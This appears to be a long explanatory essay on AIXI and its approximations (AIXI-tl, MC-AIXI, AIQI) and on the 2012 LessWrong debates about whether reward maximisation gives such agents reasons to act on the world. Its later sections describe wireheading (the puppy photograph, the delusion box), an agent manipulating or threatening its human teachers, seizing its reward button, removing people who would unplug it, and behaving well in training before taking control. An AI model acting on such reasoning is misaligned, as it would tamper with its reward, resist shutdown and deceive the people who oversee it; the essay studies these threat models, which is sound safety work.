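There are about 2ˡ programs of *l* bits, and AIXI-tl may have to run each of them for *t* steps, so each cycle takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps. If *t* is one million, a cycle takes about 10¹² steps with *l* = 20 and about 10³⁶ with *l* = 100. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps per second would finish the 20-bit cycle in a millionth of a second, but the 100-bit cycle would take 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program takes up only about as much space in a computer as twelve letters of ordinary text.

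The set-up takes even more computation, because checking all the possible proofs takes about *l_P*² × 2^(*l_P*) steps. *l_P* has to be much larger than *l*, since each proof must at least mention the program it is about. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the set-up takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps. AIXI-tl does this only once, but Hutter acknowledged that such a long set-up limits the practical significance of the bound on each cycle.

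His example of this kind of problem is an encrypted message. A common method of encryption is secure because nobody knows a fast way to find the two primes whose product forms the public key. AIXI needs very little data to learn to decrypt such messages, since a short program can find the primes by trying all the possibilities. The program would take an absurdly long time to run, which matters only for AIXI-tl, because AIXI has unlimited computing time. No practical amount of set-up time would be enough for AIXI-tl.

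Hutter's 2002 paper *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a related method that searches for proofs that other programs do the same job as a given program, and for proofs of how long they take. It then runs the program with the smallest proven time. This can remove the factor of 2ˡ, but the fixed overhead is even larger. Hutter also suggested finding programs and proofs with genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers instead of going through every string. He judged that AIXI-tl could be implemented directly, at best, for toy environments.

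### The Monte Carlo approximation

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced MC-AIXI, the first approximation of AIXI that could learn games on an ordinary workstation. Like AIXI, it averages over models of the environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Unlike AIXI-tl, it requires no proofs. It replaces both of the calculations that make AIXI impossible to run.

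MC-AIXI first replaces AIXI's set of hypotheses, all programs, with prediction suffix trees. In such a tree, the most recent bits of the history determine which branch to follow, and the end of the branch gives a probability that the next bit is 1. In one of the test games, rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always plays rock again after winning with rock, and otherwise plays at random. A small tree can capture this, because the opponent's behavior depends only on the last round. An existing data-compression method, context tree weighting, computes the exact weighted average over all trees up to a fixed depth. The time it needs for each bit grows only in proportion to the depth.

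MC-AIXI also replaces AIXI's planning. In a game on a 4×4 grid, with four actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 12 cycles, there are 8¹² possible futures, or about 70 billion. MC-AIXI simulates only a few hundred of them. It draws each simulated percept at random from its mixture of trees, and more often simulates the actions that have turned out well so far. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, had already succeeded in computer Go.

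Veness and his colleagues tested the agent on eight small games. The agent started each game without knowing the rules. The table gives the rewards, the horizon used in learning, the number of cycles of experience needed for near-optimal play, and the average reward per cycle afterwards.

| Game | Rewards | Horizon | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 1 for reaching the third cell | 10 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
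| Cheese maze | 10 for cheese, −1 for a move, −10 for hitting a wall | 8 | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 10 for gold, −1 for listening, −100 for the tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | As above, but 30 for gold, and the agent must first stand up | 4 | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 1 for reaching one corner | 12 | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss, −3 for an illegal move | 9 | 500,000 | 0.60 |
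| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | 4 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | Chips won or lost | 2 | 5 million | 0.06 |

In the tiger game, gold (a reward of 10) lies behind one door and a tiger (a reward of −100) behind the other. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time, so opening a door after listening once has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent listens twice and hears the tiger behind the same door both times, its chance of being right rises to 97 per cent and the expected reward to about 6.7. A good player therefore gives up some reward to listen again before opening a door.

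In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent beats it with rock, then play paper, because the opponent will play rock again. Scissors is as good as any other choice against a random opponent, and it is the only move that rock can beat. This strategy earns an average of 0.25 per round, and MC-AIXI scored the same. When Veness and colleagues replaced its planner with one that compared only the next action and chose the rest at random, the score fell to 0.20. In the extended tiger game, it fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The difference was small or absent in the other games, and they suspected that their modest set of games depended more on accurate prediction than on planning. MC-AIXI matched or beat two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game where they could compare the results.

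The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent received only 16 bits about nearby walls, food and visible ghosts. Its reward was 10 for each pellet, 100 for clearing the maze, −1 for each move, −10 for hitting a wall and −50 for being caught. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its trees looked back at most 96 bits, and each cycle used 26, so its predictions depended on fewer than four cycles of history. In an empty corridor, that may not have been enough for it to work out where it had come from.

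Veness and his colleagues named two main limitations of MC-AIXI. First, it performs badly if a tree of limited depth cannot predict its environment, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real-world images or sound. Second, it couldn't plan far enough ahead to explore as AIXI does, by working out the value of new information, so they had to make it choose random actions during learning, at a rate that gradually fell. MC-AIXI keeps AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses, but not its generality or its way of deciding when to explore.

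### Richer models and neural networks

Veness and his colleagues suggested having the trees branch on the answers to logical questions about the history instead of just on its last bits. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) took up a similar idea. Its agent selects a useful set of yes-or-no questions and plans with the same kind of tree search. The paper described this agent as the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date, but said that whether anyone could build a good practical approximation was still an open question twenty years after AIXI's introduction.

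Neural networks can also approximate the prediction half of AIXI. For *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by universal Turing machines. A network that learned to predict this data perfectly would behave like Solomonoff's predictor. These networks did not choose actions or maximise reward, so they were not agents.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much a network's inevitable training error affects its predictions. Averaged over environments, weighted by the prior, a small training error adds only a small prediction error. But in a particular environment that needs *n* bits to describe, the added error can be as large as the training error multiplied by about 2ⁿ.

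Their construction shows why, using a network that predicts perfectly except after one opening sequence, which has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in training. After that opening, the network guesses the next 1,000 bits as if tossing a coin. This adds at most a thousandth of a bit to its average training loss, so the fault would be almost invisible. But in an environment that always begins with that opening, the network makes all 1,000 bad predictions.

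An agent that plans with such a network has a further problem, because its own choices determine which predictions matter. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that training does not constrain the network's predictions about actions absent from the training data. A planner looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to select actions whose rewards the network overestimates. Rare actions can also multiply the effect of rare environments. If the planner twice takes an action that appeared only once in every hundred choices during training, the possible error can grow by a factor of 10,000. MC-AIXI's random exploration gave crude protection against this, because the agent tried every action many times before anyone measured its score.

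### An agent that predicts its own reward

AIQI, the agent that Kim and Lee described in February 2026, predicts the return from each available action without modeling the environment or simulating futures. The return is the total reward over the next *H* cycles, with later rewards counting for less. AIQI bases each prediction on the returns that have tended to follow that action after histories like the present one. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, except when it occasionally chooses at random.

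AIQI still uses a mixture of hypotheses, but each hypothesis predicts returns rather than percepts. The agent does not know the return from an action until *H* cycles later, so Kim and Lee use *N* predictors that take turns, where *N* is at least *H*. Each predictor handles every *N*th cycle, so by its next turn, the agent knows how its last prediction turned out.

How close AIQI eventually gets to the best achievable reward depends on its settings. Suppose each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, and we want the gap to settle, with probability 1, at 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and Lee's main theorem then requires the agent to look 66 cycles ahead, divide the possible returns into at least 1,000 levels, use at least 104 predictors, and act at random no more than once in 1,000 cycles. The theorem gives no limit on how long the learning takes.

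The theorem also assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true pattern of its returns, which depends on its own behaviour. Kim and Lee show that a suitable set of hypotheses exists if the agent can use a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device, which no computer could provide, that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

Because AIQI learns the value of actions from what followed them, it can go wrong when it learns from somebody else's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with a game in which the player makes a fixed number of moves in a row. Choosing option A every time earns 1. Starting with any other option earns a small sure reward, say 0.3. Starting with A and then switching earns nothing. If AIQI watches a player who starts with A but completes the sequence only 15 per cent of the time, the observed value of starting with A is 0.15. This is less than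 0.3, so AIQI takes the sure reward. AIXI would use the same record to learn the rules of the game, and would then complete the sequence itself.

Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI with context tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, running each experiment with eight random seeds. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three games, since it doesn't simulate futures. To keep the running time manageable, though, they stopped MC-AIXI after 10,000 cycles, while AIQI had 100,000. In the earlier tests, MC-AIXI had needed 5 million cycles to play poker well. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI can reach optimal play with far more computation, so their comparison is about speed. Their theorem doesn't cover the version of AIQI they tested, because that version used only 9 or 13 levels of return and no more predictors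 than the number of cycles it looked ahead.

AIQI is still relevant to what a universal agent wants because it shows that, in theory, an agent can come close to the best possible reward in any environment its assumptions cover without an explicit model of that environment. One of its hypotheses might simulate the world to predict returns, but the definition only requires the agent to predict a number computed from its own future rewards.

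### Why the games cannot reveal an interest in the world

In the cheese maze, MC-AIXI receives nine bits in each cycle, four describing the surrounding walls and five encoding the reward. The bits and the agent's behaviour would have been the same if the programmer had called the cheese a battery charger or given it no name, although the maze makes it natural to say that the agent wants the cheese.

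A second agent with a world-directed utility function, one that scores the mouse's position and ignores the reward, would take the same path through the maze, because the reward of 10 arrives only when the mouse reaches the cheese. To tell the two agents apart, we would need a maze where the reward and the cheese can come separately, perhaps with a lever that produces a reward of 10 and no cheese. None of the games in either set of experiments has anything like this. Each is a short program with a fixed rule for calculating the reward, and no move can alter that rule. The agents also had no action that could affect the computer they were running on, its power supply or the people watching.

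Even if the agents had had such an action, they could hardly have planned to use it. They looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, and an instrumental goal, such as keeping the computer switched on, pays off only over a longer period. An action and its percept together took up 3 to 26 bits in these games, and MC-AIXI's trees could capture patterns only in the last 32 to 96 bits of history, so they could not represent a hypothesis about a laboratory with people in it. AIXI's hypotheses include such worlds, and its horizon can be as long as we like.

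The good behaviour of these agents therefore isn't evidence that AIXI would leave the source of its reward alone. We also can't infer from their skill at poker that they wanted chips. An informative experiment would need an environment where some action changes how the reward reaches the agent, and an agent that can discover this.

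## The view that AIXI solves a formal problem and wants nothing in the world

The dispute about what AIXI would want has mostly concerned its formula rather than experiments. In 2012, users of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI risk, argued about it in several long threads. One side held that AIXI is a procedure for solving a mathematical problem, and that nothing in the procedure amounts to wanting anything in the world. The main advocate was a user called Dmytry, whom others identified with the account private_messaging. A commenter in the thread *How many people here agree with Holden* addresses the writer of the opening post by both names. Others also contributed arguments, sometimes without accepting the whole view.

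In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI risk. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) praised Hutter for specifying AIXI so precisely that Hutter realised, after talking to the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

The sceptics wanted a mathematical proof that AIXI would turn against people, and one said they would change their mind immediately if they saw one. An opponent replied that such a proof would need a formal statement of what people want, which nobody had. The sceptic then suggested a smaller theorem about whether AIXI's mathematics distinguishes between getting reward by doing the task and getting it by tampering with the input (wireheading).

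### The simulated wing

One participant's example was a program that designs an aircraft wing. It proposes a shape, runs a fluid simulator, measures something such as the ratio of lift to drag, and repeats this a vast number of times. It is a powerful optimiser, but everything it optimises is inside the computer. To improve a real wing in a workshop, the program would also need a model of the workshop, a way of telling which part of the model stands for the wing, and a way of carrying out its plan with real tools. The participant thought that people see how well the first kind of program works and then imagine the second kind, without noticing how much they have added.

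Suppose the best design that the simulator scores correctly has a ratio of 20, but a bug gives a ratio of 1,000 to any wing with a narrow slot in it. The program reports the slotted wing. An engineer would call this a failure because the real wing would fly badly, but the program has completed its only task, which is to find the highest simulated ratio.

AIXI resembles the wing program in that it weighs its environment programs internally, but it also acts and receives a percept after each action. If one of its environment programs had the slot bug and AIXI built the slotted wing, the next measurement would contradict that program and AIXI would discard it. AIXI's environment programs therefore have to match the world in a way that the wing program's simulator does not, but only in the percepts they predict. AIXI would keep two programs that model the wing differently if both predicted every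 measurement correctly.

The same participant also objected to the term "optimisation processes", which many on LessWrong used for AI systems. An opponent had described such a process as one that modifies its environment to achieve a predetermined result. The participant replied that almost nothing we call intelligent fits this description, since evolution has no predetermined result, humanity as a whole has never worked towards one, and circuit-design programs don't modify their environment. The participant argued that the description fits only the dangerous machines whose likelihood was in dispute.

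A more intelligent agent does not necessarily affect its environment more. Suppose two agents have the same goals, including leaving the world much as it would have been without them, but one agent is faster. The faster agent can examine more plans, so it is more likely to find one that completes its other tasks with little disturbance. An observer who judged intelligence by visible changes to the world would then wrongly rank the slower agent higher.

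### What a utility function refers to

A related argument concerns the word "utility". Economists use it to describe and predict people's choices, usually between real things such as bread and holidays. In the design of an artificial agent, a utility function takes a description and returns a number. The description might contain a variable called "paperclips", but the function would work the same way if the variable were called *x*. According to this argument, the function refers to real paperclips only if a reader interprets the variable that way.

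The thread *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* (2012) contains a challenge based on this point. The thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that motivation and intelligence are essentially unrelated, so a superintelligence could have nearly any goal. Its defenders often illustrate it with a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A sceptic asked them to define such a machine, allowing them unlimited computing power. They could give the machine senses, but not a ready-made count of the paperclips in the world.

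The sceptic argued that the obvious attempts would not produce the machine in the story. A system with a vague instruction to make paperclips might put one paperclip in a box lined with mirrors and announce that it had made infinitely many. It might also edit its own code so that the test for success always came out true. To get the familiar disaster, the machine has to understand that "paperclips" means real ones, yet fail to understand that its owner wants only a reasonable number and doesn't want them the size of a quark. The sceptic considered this a very narrow range of misunderstandings. (A user called cousin_it answered with a design for a paperclip maker in the Game of Life, a grid world with simple rules, where the machine starts with a complete description of its surroundings.)

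Philosophers commonly cite AIXI as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that can have essentially arbitrary goals, as Stuart Armstrong does in *General Purpose Intelligence*. AIXI is a good example if a "goal" is a number to be maximised, because we can attach the reward to anything we can compute from its input. But its formula has no place for a utility function over the world, so AIXI is a poor example if "goal" is meant in that sense.

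But a number can be connected to the world by its causes as well as by a reader's interpretation. A fuel gauge moves because a float rises and falls in the tank, whether or not anyone looks at the gauge. AIXI's reward also has causes, such as a teacher pressing a button or a circuit measuring a battery. The total reward can depend on these causes even if the function that adds up rewards doesn't refer to them.

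### The theorem prover

When somebody argued that AIXI would rewire itself to enjoy permanent reward, another participant replied by comparing AIXI to a program that searches for a proof of a theorem. The program checks possible proofs one by one. It has no option to choose an easier theorem, or to give up on theorems and be happy instead. The participant held that self-awareness and pleasure-seeking do not arise naturally in optimisation processes, and that a designer would have to build them in. A change to the agent's utility function would also generally look worthless when judged by its current function.

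The argument counts against one view of AIXI, in which the agent replaces its goal with an easier one. AIXI evaluates every possible action by the sum of its rewards, and no action can change how the formula defines that sum.

The person this argument was aimed at pointed out that they had proposed something different, which was to change the inputs and leave the rule for scoring them alone. That distinction doesn't arise for the theorem prover, because the checker judges a proof by its text, and nothing in a proof can alter the checker. AIXI searches through actions, and an action can have any effect that an environment program gives it. One program might predict that a certain action will turn on a light, and another that it will disconnect a cable and change every later percept.

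Suppose we changed the theorem prover to match, so that it prints its attempts on paper, a clerk checks them, and the program maximises the predicted number of times the clerk presses a button marked "correct". The program could get the button pressed by printing a valid proof. It could also mislead or bribe the clerk, if it could print a suitable message and predict its effect. So the comparison with theorem proving depends on whether AIXI's rewards come from an incorruptible rule, which AIXI's definition doesn't specify.

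### A will that is hard to build and useless for solving problems

One sceptic, considering what people were likely to build, wrote that a will "to really live and really do stuff" would be very hard to implement and would add nothing to a machine's engineering ability. A machine with such a will would therefore be no better at engineering than rival laboratories' tools, and would have no special means of overpowering everyone else.

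The same sceptic said it would be a warning sign if engineers had extremely powerful tools that kept passing their own success tests without doing the work, so often that the tools were of little use. The sceptic thought somebody might eventually fix that fault and release something dangerous, but saw little reason to worry without such tools.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible, not how common they are. One commenter in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* observed that it would still be true if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the goals a first AI might start with led it to destroy humanity. The commenter expected simple goals to be much more common than complicated ones, and thought the simplest might turn out to be harmless.

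There was little dispute that a real-world goal would be hard to specify, since Yudkowsky also considered this an unsolved problem. Whether such a goal would be useless is less clear, because "a will to act on reality" covers both having a goal about the world and acting on the world. Neither helps with the wing in the simulator or a theorem on paper, since the computer already has all the information it needs. But answering a question about an unfamiliar environment may require information that an agent can get only by trying something. AIXI conducts experiments for this reason whenever they raise its expected reward.

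The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists further ways acting could help a system that only answers questions. It might simplify or control part of the world to make questions about that part easier, or manipulate its users into asking easy questions. It could do either just to improve its score. The sceptic's claim is therefore plausible if it means that the system has no goals about the world for its own sake, but false if it means that the system has no reason to act on the world.

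Software companies also have ordinary reasons to let programs act. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software doesn't wait for a person to approve its decisions. A car's stability control applies the brakes by itself, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. A builder may connect a machine to brakes or a stock exchange without any interest in giving it a will.

### What Yudkowsky granted about sense data

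An opponent of the sceptics supported their technical point in an exchange about "tool AI". Karnofsky had distinguished agents, which act to maximise something, from tools, which produce information for people to use as they like. His standard example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. He thought the Singularity Institute had neglected the possibility of building advanced AI as a tool.

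In a comment on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky described how this might work with a practical approximation of AIXI. The program would calculate the best policy from Hutter's equation and print it in readable form. Users could also query the program about the policy's effects on anything they chose, but it could not carry the policy out. People would examine the answers, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then implement the policy by other means. Karnofsky argued that this would let researchers learn from experiments instead of trying to prove a design safe in advance.

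Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not do what the proposal required. Its hypotheses are programs of every kind, and the user does not know what their internal workings represent. One program might describe the universe in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields or cellular automata. They share only their final output, a prediction of the next sensory input.

Suppose a designer wants AIXI to keep a coat dry, and three of AIXI's environment programs fit the history equally well and make the same predictions.

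| Environment program | What it keeps track of | How the coat appears |
|---|---|---|
| First | The position of every atom in the street | As about 10²⁶ unlabelled atoms |
| Second | Weather, people and clothes | As one number, from 0 (dry) to 1 (soaked) |
| Third | A long list of camera images | Only as coloured dots in some of the images |

The designer needs a rule that takes the internal state of any environment program and returns the wetness of the coat. A rule that finds the right number in the second program would return something meaningless from the first. The third program has no wetness to find, because it contains only what the camera would show. A designer could write a separate rule for each of these three programs, but AIXI has infinitely many programs and nobody has labelled their contents.

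The AIXI formula avoids this difficulty because it depends only on the programs' outputs, which all use the same code for percepts, and not on their internal states. The designer could put a moisture sensor in the coat's collar and reward AIXI for a low reading. Yudkowsky agreed that we can make AIXI optimise any function of its sense data in this way, including reward. But he wrote, "We can't get it to optimize a quality of the external universe." He called this a deep problem that the formalism was designed to avoid. Wyeth and Hutter later extended AIXI so that the agent can assign a utility to any history, but this does not solve the problem, since a history contains only actions and percepts.

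Karnofsky answered that ordinary software deals with similar problems all the time. Google Maps has limited inputs and doesn't reason as people do, yet it makes useful predictions about real journeys and displays them clearly. Yudkowsky said he had meant only that AIXI could not represent Karnofsky's proposal, not that all AI would be like AIXI.

Google Maps can answer questions about roads because its programmers decided that its data would consist of roads, junctions and distances. The wing simulator has variables that its programmers chose to stand for a wing. AIXI has no such predefined terms, because its designer left open every possible way of describing the world. Yudkowsky's point therefore applies to AIXI and to other agents that consider hypotheses of every kind, but it doesn't show that every AI system lacks a vocabulary for the world.

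### The mistake of leaving out the reward

Some defenders of this view have gone further and said that AIXI only predicts its input, so it has no reward and cannot want anything. This describes Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI contains, rather than AIXI as a whole.

A Solomonoff predictor only gives probabilities for the next input, whereas AIXI's formula also contains the rewards and the maxima that select an action.

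One participant in a discussion of this point proposed testing whether a computation is an optimiser by asking whether the simplest explanation of its behaviour refers to the future effects of its output. For the chess computer Deep Blue, "it makes the moves that lead to a win" is a much simpler explanation than a full listing of its code. AIXI passes this test by definition, because the simplest explanation of its behaviour is that it takes the actions with the highest expected reward. A Solomonoff predictor does not pass in this way, because the bits it has already received fully explain its output.

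The stronger arguments for the view don't depend on this mistake. Their claim is that AIXI does maximise reward, but that maximising a number in the input is not the same as wanting something in the world.

### Three separate claims

In the debates, people often treated the view as a single position that one had to accept or reject. It combines three claims:

- AIXI's formula contains no term for the state of the outside world.
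- AIXI has no reason to affect the outside world.
- AIXI is not dangerous.

The sceptics were right that AIXI's formula has no term for the world, as we can confirm by reading it. The same is true of AIXI-tl, whose ratings concern only expected reward. Yudkowsky accepted this in the comment about sense data, although he had written that AIXI would kill its users. He may have been wrong about what AIXI would do, but he wasn't contradicting himself, because the lack of a world term doesn't settle what AIXI has reason to do.

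A thermostat, an example mentioned by a commenter in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, can change a room's temperature without containing any representation of the room. It has only a reading from a sensor. If it is set to 20 degrees and the reading is 17, it turns on the heating and the room gets warmer. Another commenter replied that the thermostat's purpose really belongs to the people who made it. That may be the best account of whose purpose it is, but the thermostat's effect on the room doesn't depend on the answer.

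If AIXI replaced the thermostat, it could receive a reward of 1 whenever the sensor read 20 and 0 otherwise. Once experience had eliminated the programs that didn't predict more reward from turning on the heating, AIXI would turn it on. It would have a reason to warm the room, but only as an instrumental goal. The sceptics are right that AIXI would not want a warm room, in the sense that it would be indifferent between heating the room and holding a candle to the sensor if both had the same expected reward.

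To show that AIXI has no reason to affect the world, we would also have to show that no change it could make to the world would raise its expected reward. That would be true if its reward were 1 whatever it did, and it could be true if AIXI only wrote proofs for a checker it could not influence. But people who want AIXI to do physical work have to make its reward depend on the results, which gives it a reason to produce them. A sceptic can still reply that AIXI would soon find an easier source of reward and do nothing else, but the missing term doesn't settle what AIXI would do to get and keep that reward.

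The claim that AIXI is harmless needs even more support, because a system can be dangerous without having any reason to affect the world. One of the sceptics gave an example in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*. A program searches in simulation for a virus with certain properties, and somebody has connected its output to a laboratory that makes and releases the virus. The program could kill everyone, including the people who run it, while optimising nothing outside its simulation. The sceptic argued that this would be people misusing a tool, not a machine pursuing a goal in the world. The distinction is fair, but it concerns who is to blame and does not make the program safe. Gwern likewise notes that people could misuse even a system that was safely confined to answering questions.

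A program can also cause harm through its answers alone. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* discusses a patient who asks a planning program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Even if AIXI's only output were text on a screen, the person reading it would be part of its environment, and the text's effects on that person could change AIXI's later percepts.

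One participant in the debates had been about to sketch a proof, based on symmetry, that AIXI is benign. AIXI's formula does treat a harmful action and a harmless one symmetrically if they have exactly the same expected reward, but that means it favors neither. The formula has no term for the world, and so none for the people in it. If one of the two actions would injure a bystander, AIXI's choice between them depends on whatever rule its designer adopted for breaking ties.

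## The view that maximising reward gives AIXI reasons to act on the world

In the thermostat example, AIXI would learn to act on the room's temperature without caring about it, because the temperature affects its reward. People who consider AIXI dangerous think this indifference is the problem, because AIXI would treat everything that affects its reward as something to use or get around.

### The puppy and the photograph

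A participant in the 2012 LessWrong debates imagined AIXI controlling a robot with a camera and receiving a high reward whenever the camera showed a happy puppy. In a laboratory where the robot can only follow the puppy or ignore it, it follows the puppy, and a visitor might conclude that it likes dogs. But if the robot has a printer and sticky tape, it can get the most reward by printing a photograph of a happy puppy and taping it to the lens.

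Suppose the reward is 1 for each step with a puppy in view. A real puppy runs about and is in view for 80 per cent of the steps. Printing a photograph of the puppy and taping it up takes 5 steps without reward, after which the photograph earns 1 every step. Over 100 steps, following the puppy earns 80 and the photograph earns 95. Over 20 steps, following the puppy earns 16 and the photograph earns 15, so AIXI follows the puppy. The photograph earns more over any horizon longer than 25 steps. A short trial could therefore mislead observers about what the same agent would do later.

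The sceptics asked whether AIXI's mathematics distinguishes doing the task from tampering with the input. It does, but only by the reward expected from each.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a reward. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward measures what it was built to measure, but that is a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement itself. A designer can respond to the first problem by choosing a better measure, but this does not help if the agent can tamper with the new measurement too.

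By 2003, Hutter had published a similar worry that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by "psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers'", or by threatening them. He thought any successful AI would cause this problem, not just AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies the point to AIXI, arguing that controlling the reward button is a better strategy for it than working out what the person at the button wants. It adds that such a system might behave as intended during training while planning to take control afterwards.

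*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a move that changes the reward signal, which the MC-AIXI and AIQI games lacked. In one of its grid worlds, a tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest number the software can safely handle. The demonstration illustrates the logic of wireheading but doesn't test whether an agent would discover it in a realistic setting. A tile with an enormous prize on it would have produced the same percepts and given the agent the same reason to step on it.

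### Keeping the reward once it is high

AIXI would have a reason to act on the world even after wireheading, because it maximises the sum of its rewards up to its horizon and would lose future reward if somebody took the photograph off the lens. One of the sceptics accepted that AIXI would wirehead, but expected it to do nothing ambitious afterwards. That would be right if AIXI maximised only its next reward.

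Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 at each step for 1,000 steps, but before each step there is a 0.1 per cent chance that reward ends for good. If AIXI does nothing about the risk, its expected total reward is 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 632. If it instead uses the first 50 steps to remove the risk, it receives no reward during those steps. It has a 95.1 per cent chance of finishing them before reward ends, and would then receive 1 at each of the remaining 950 steps. Its expected total is therefore 0.951 × 950, or about 904.

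The advantage depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Expected reward if AIXI ignores the risk | Expected reward if AIXI spends 50 steps removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 49 | 0 |
| 200 steps | 181 | 143 |
| 1,000 steps | 632 | 904 |
| 10,000 steps | 999 | 9,464 |

With a horizon of 50 steps, removing the risk earns AIXI nothing, because no reward after it finishes counts. The two choices are almost equal at 388 steps, and with longer horizons AIXI removes the risk. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, it would give up to 215 steps of reward to do so.

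Protecting the reward is an instrumental goal here. The participant who described the puppy camera gave a larger example, an asteroid due to destroy AIXI's machine in 2036. AIXI would build a rocket to deflect it, perhaps taking over some factories, and then go back to its maximum reward. The participant then asked readers to replace the asteroid with a person who planned to unplug the machine. (Whether AIXI could understand that unplugging would end its rewards is a separate dispute, about whether it can represent its own hardware.)

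The arithmetic gives AIXI a reason to reduce the risk, but doesn't determine how AIXI would reduce it. If the easiest way to keep people from removing the photograph were to do useful work for them, AIXI would do useful work. The argument that AIXI would be dangerous also depends on the claim that controlling or removing people would be more reliable than keeping them satisfied.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, studied when an agent would leave people alone. They divided a universe into regions, gave an agent a utility function over the final states of those regions, and let it use resources from one region in another. An agent may act even in a region it is completely indifferent to. For example, it may build solar panels there because they eventually produce more energy than it took to build them, and it can use the surplus in a region it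 does value. In their model, an agent will trade with others only while trade brings it more than taking their resources by force.

Their agent values states of the world, so the result does not apply to AIXI as it stands. But AIXI is indifferent to every region in their sense, and acts on a region only if doing so raises its expected reward. It therefore has the same kind of reason as their agent to collect energy or materials if having more would make its reward safer, but no such reason if the reward were already perfectly safe.

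### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined which kinds of agent would tamper with their inputs. They imagined a device called a delusion box between an AIXI-like agent and its environment. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action on the environment and a short program for the box, which can change the observation in any way. At first the box changes nothing. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

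They compared four agents that use the same method of planning but maximise different quantities.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Its rewards | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Displays the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Produces an easily predictable sequence |
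| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent, which includes AIXI as a special case, doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it can earn an average of 0.5 per step by honest means if the box exists. Ring and Orseau allow that it might earn the maximum of 1 by honest means if there is no box. If the agent assigns probability *p* to the box existing, using the box has an expected reward of at least *p*, and not using it has an expected reward of at most 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*). The agent therefore uses the box once *p* exceeds two-thirds, and possibly sooner.

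The goal-seeking agent may need even less evidence. In the paper, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the agent needs 10 steps to actually reach the goal, but only 5 steps of false observations to satisfy the test for success, it uses the box once *p* exceeds 1 in 32. The agent may have an everyday goal, such as reaching a particular place, but its utility function depends only on observations, so false observations can satisfy it even if the agent never gets there. Replacing AIXI's reward with a function of its other inputs would therefore not solve the problem.

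Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to rule out environment programs with as much total weight as it can. If it fills its observations with the output of a program it wrote itself, it learns nothing about the environment behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to implementing general intelligence. But an agent that looks for outcomes it can't predict has no reason to spare bystanders from its experiments.

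The box also affects the agents that use it in different ways. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them to the world. The reward-seeking agent can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information. The next stage of their argument depends on this, because an agent that can still see can avoid threats.

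### Why the reward-seeker acts like a survivor

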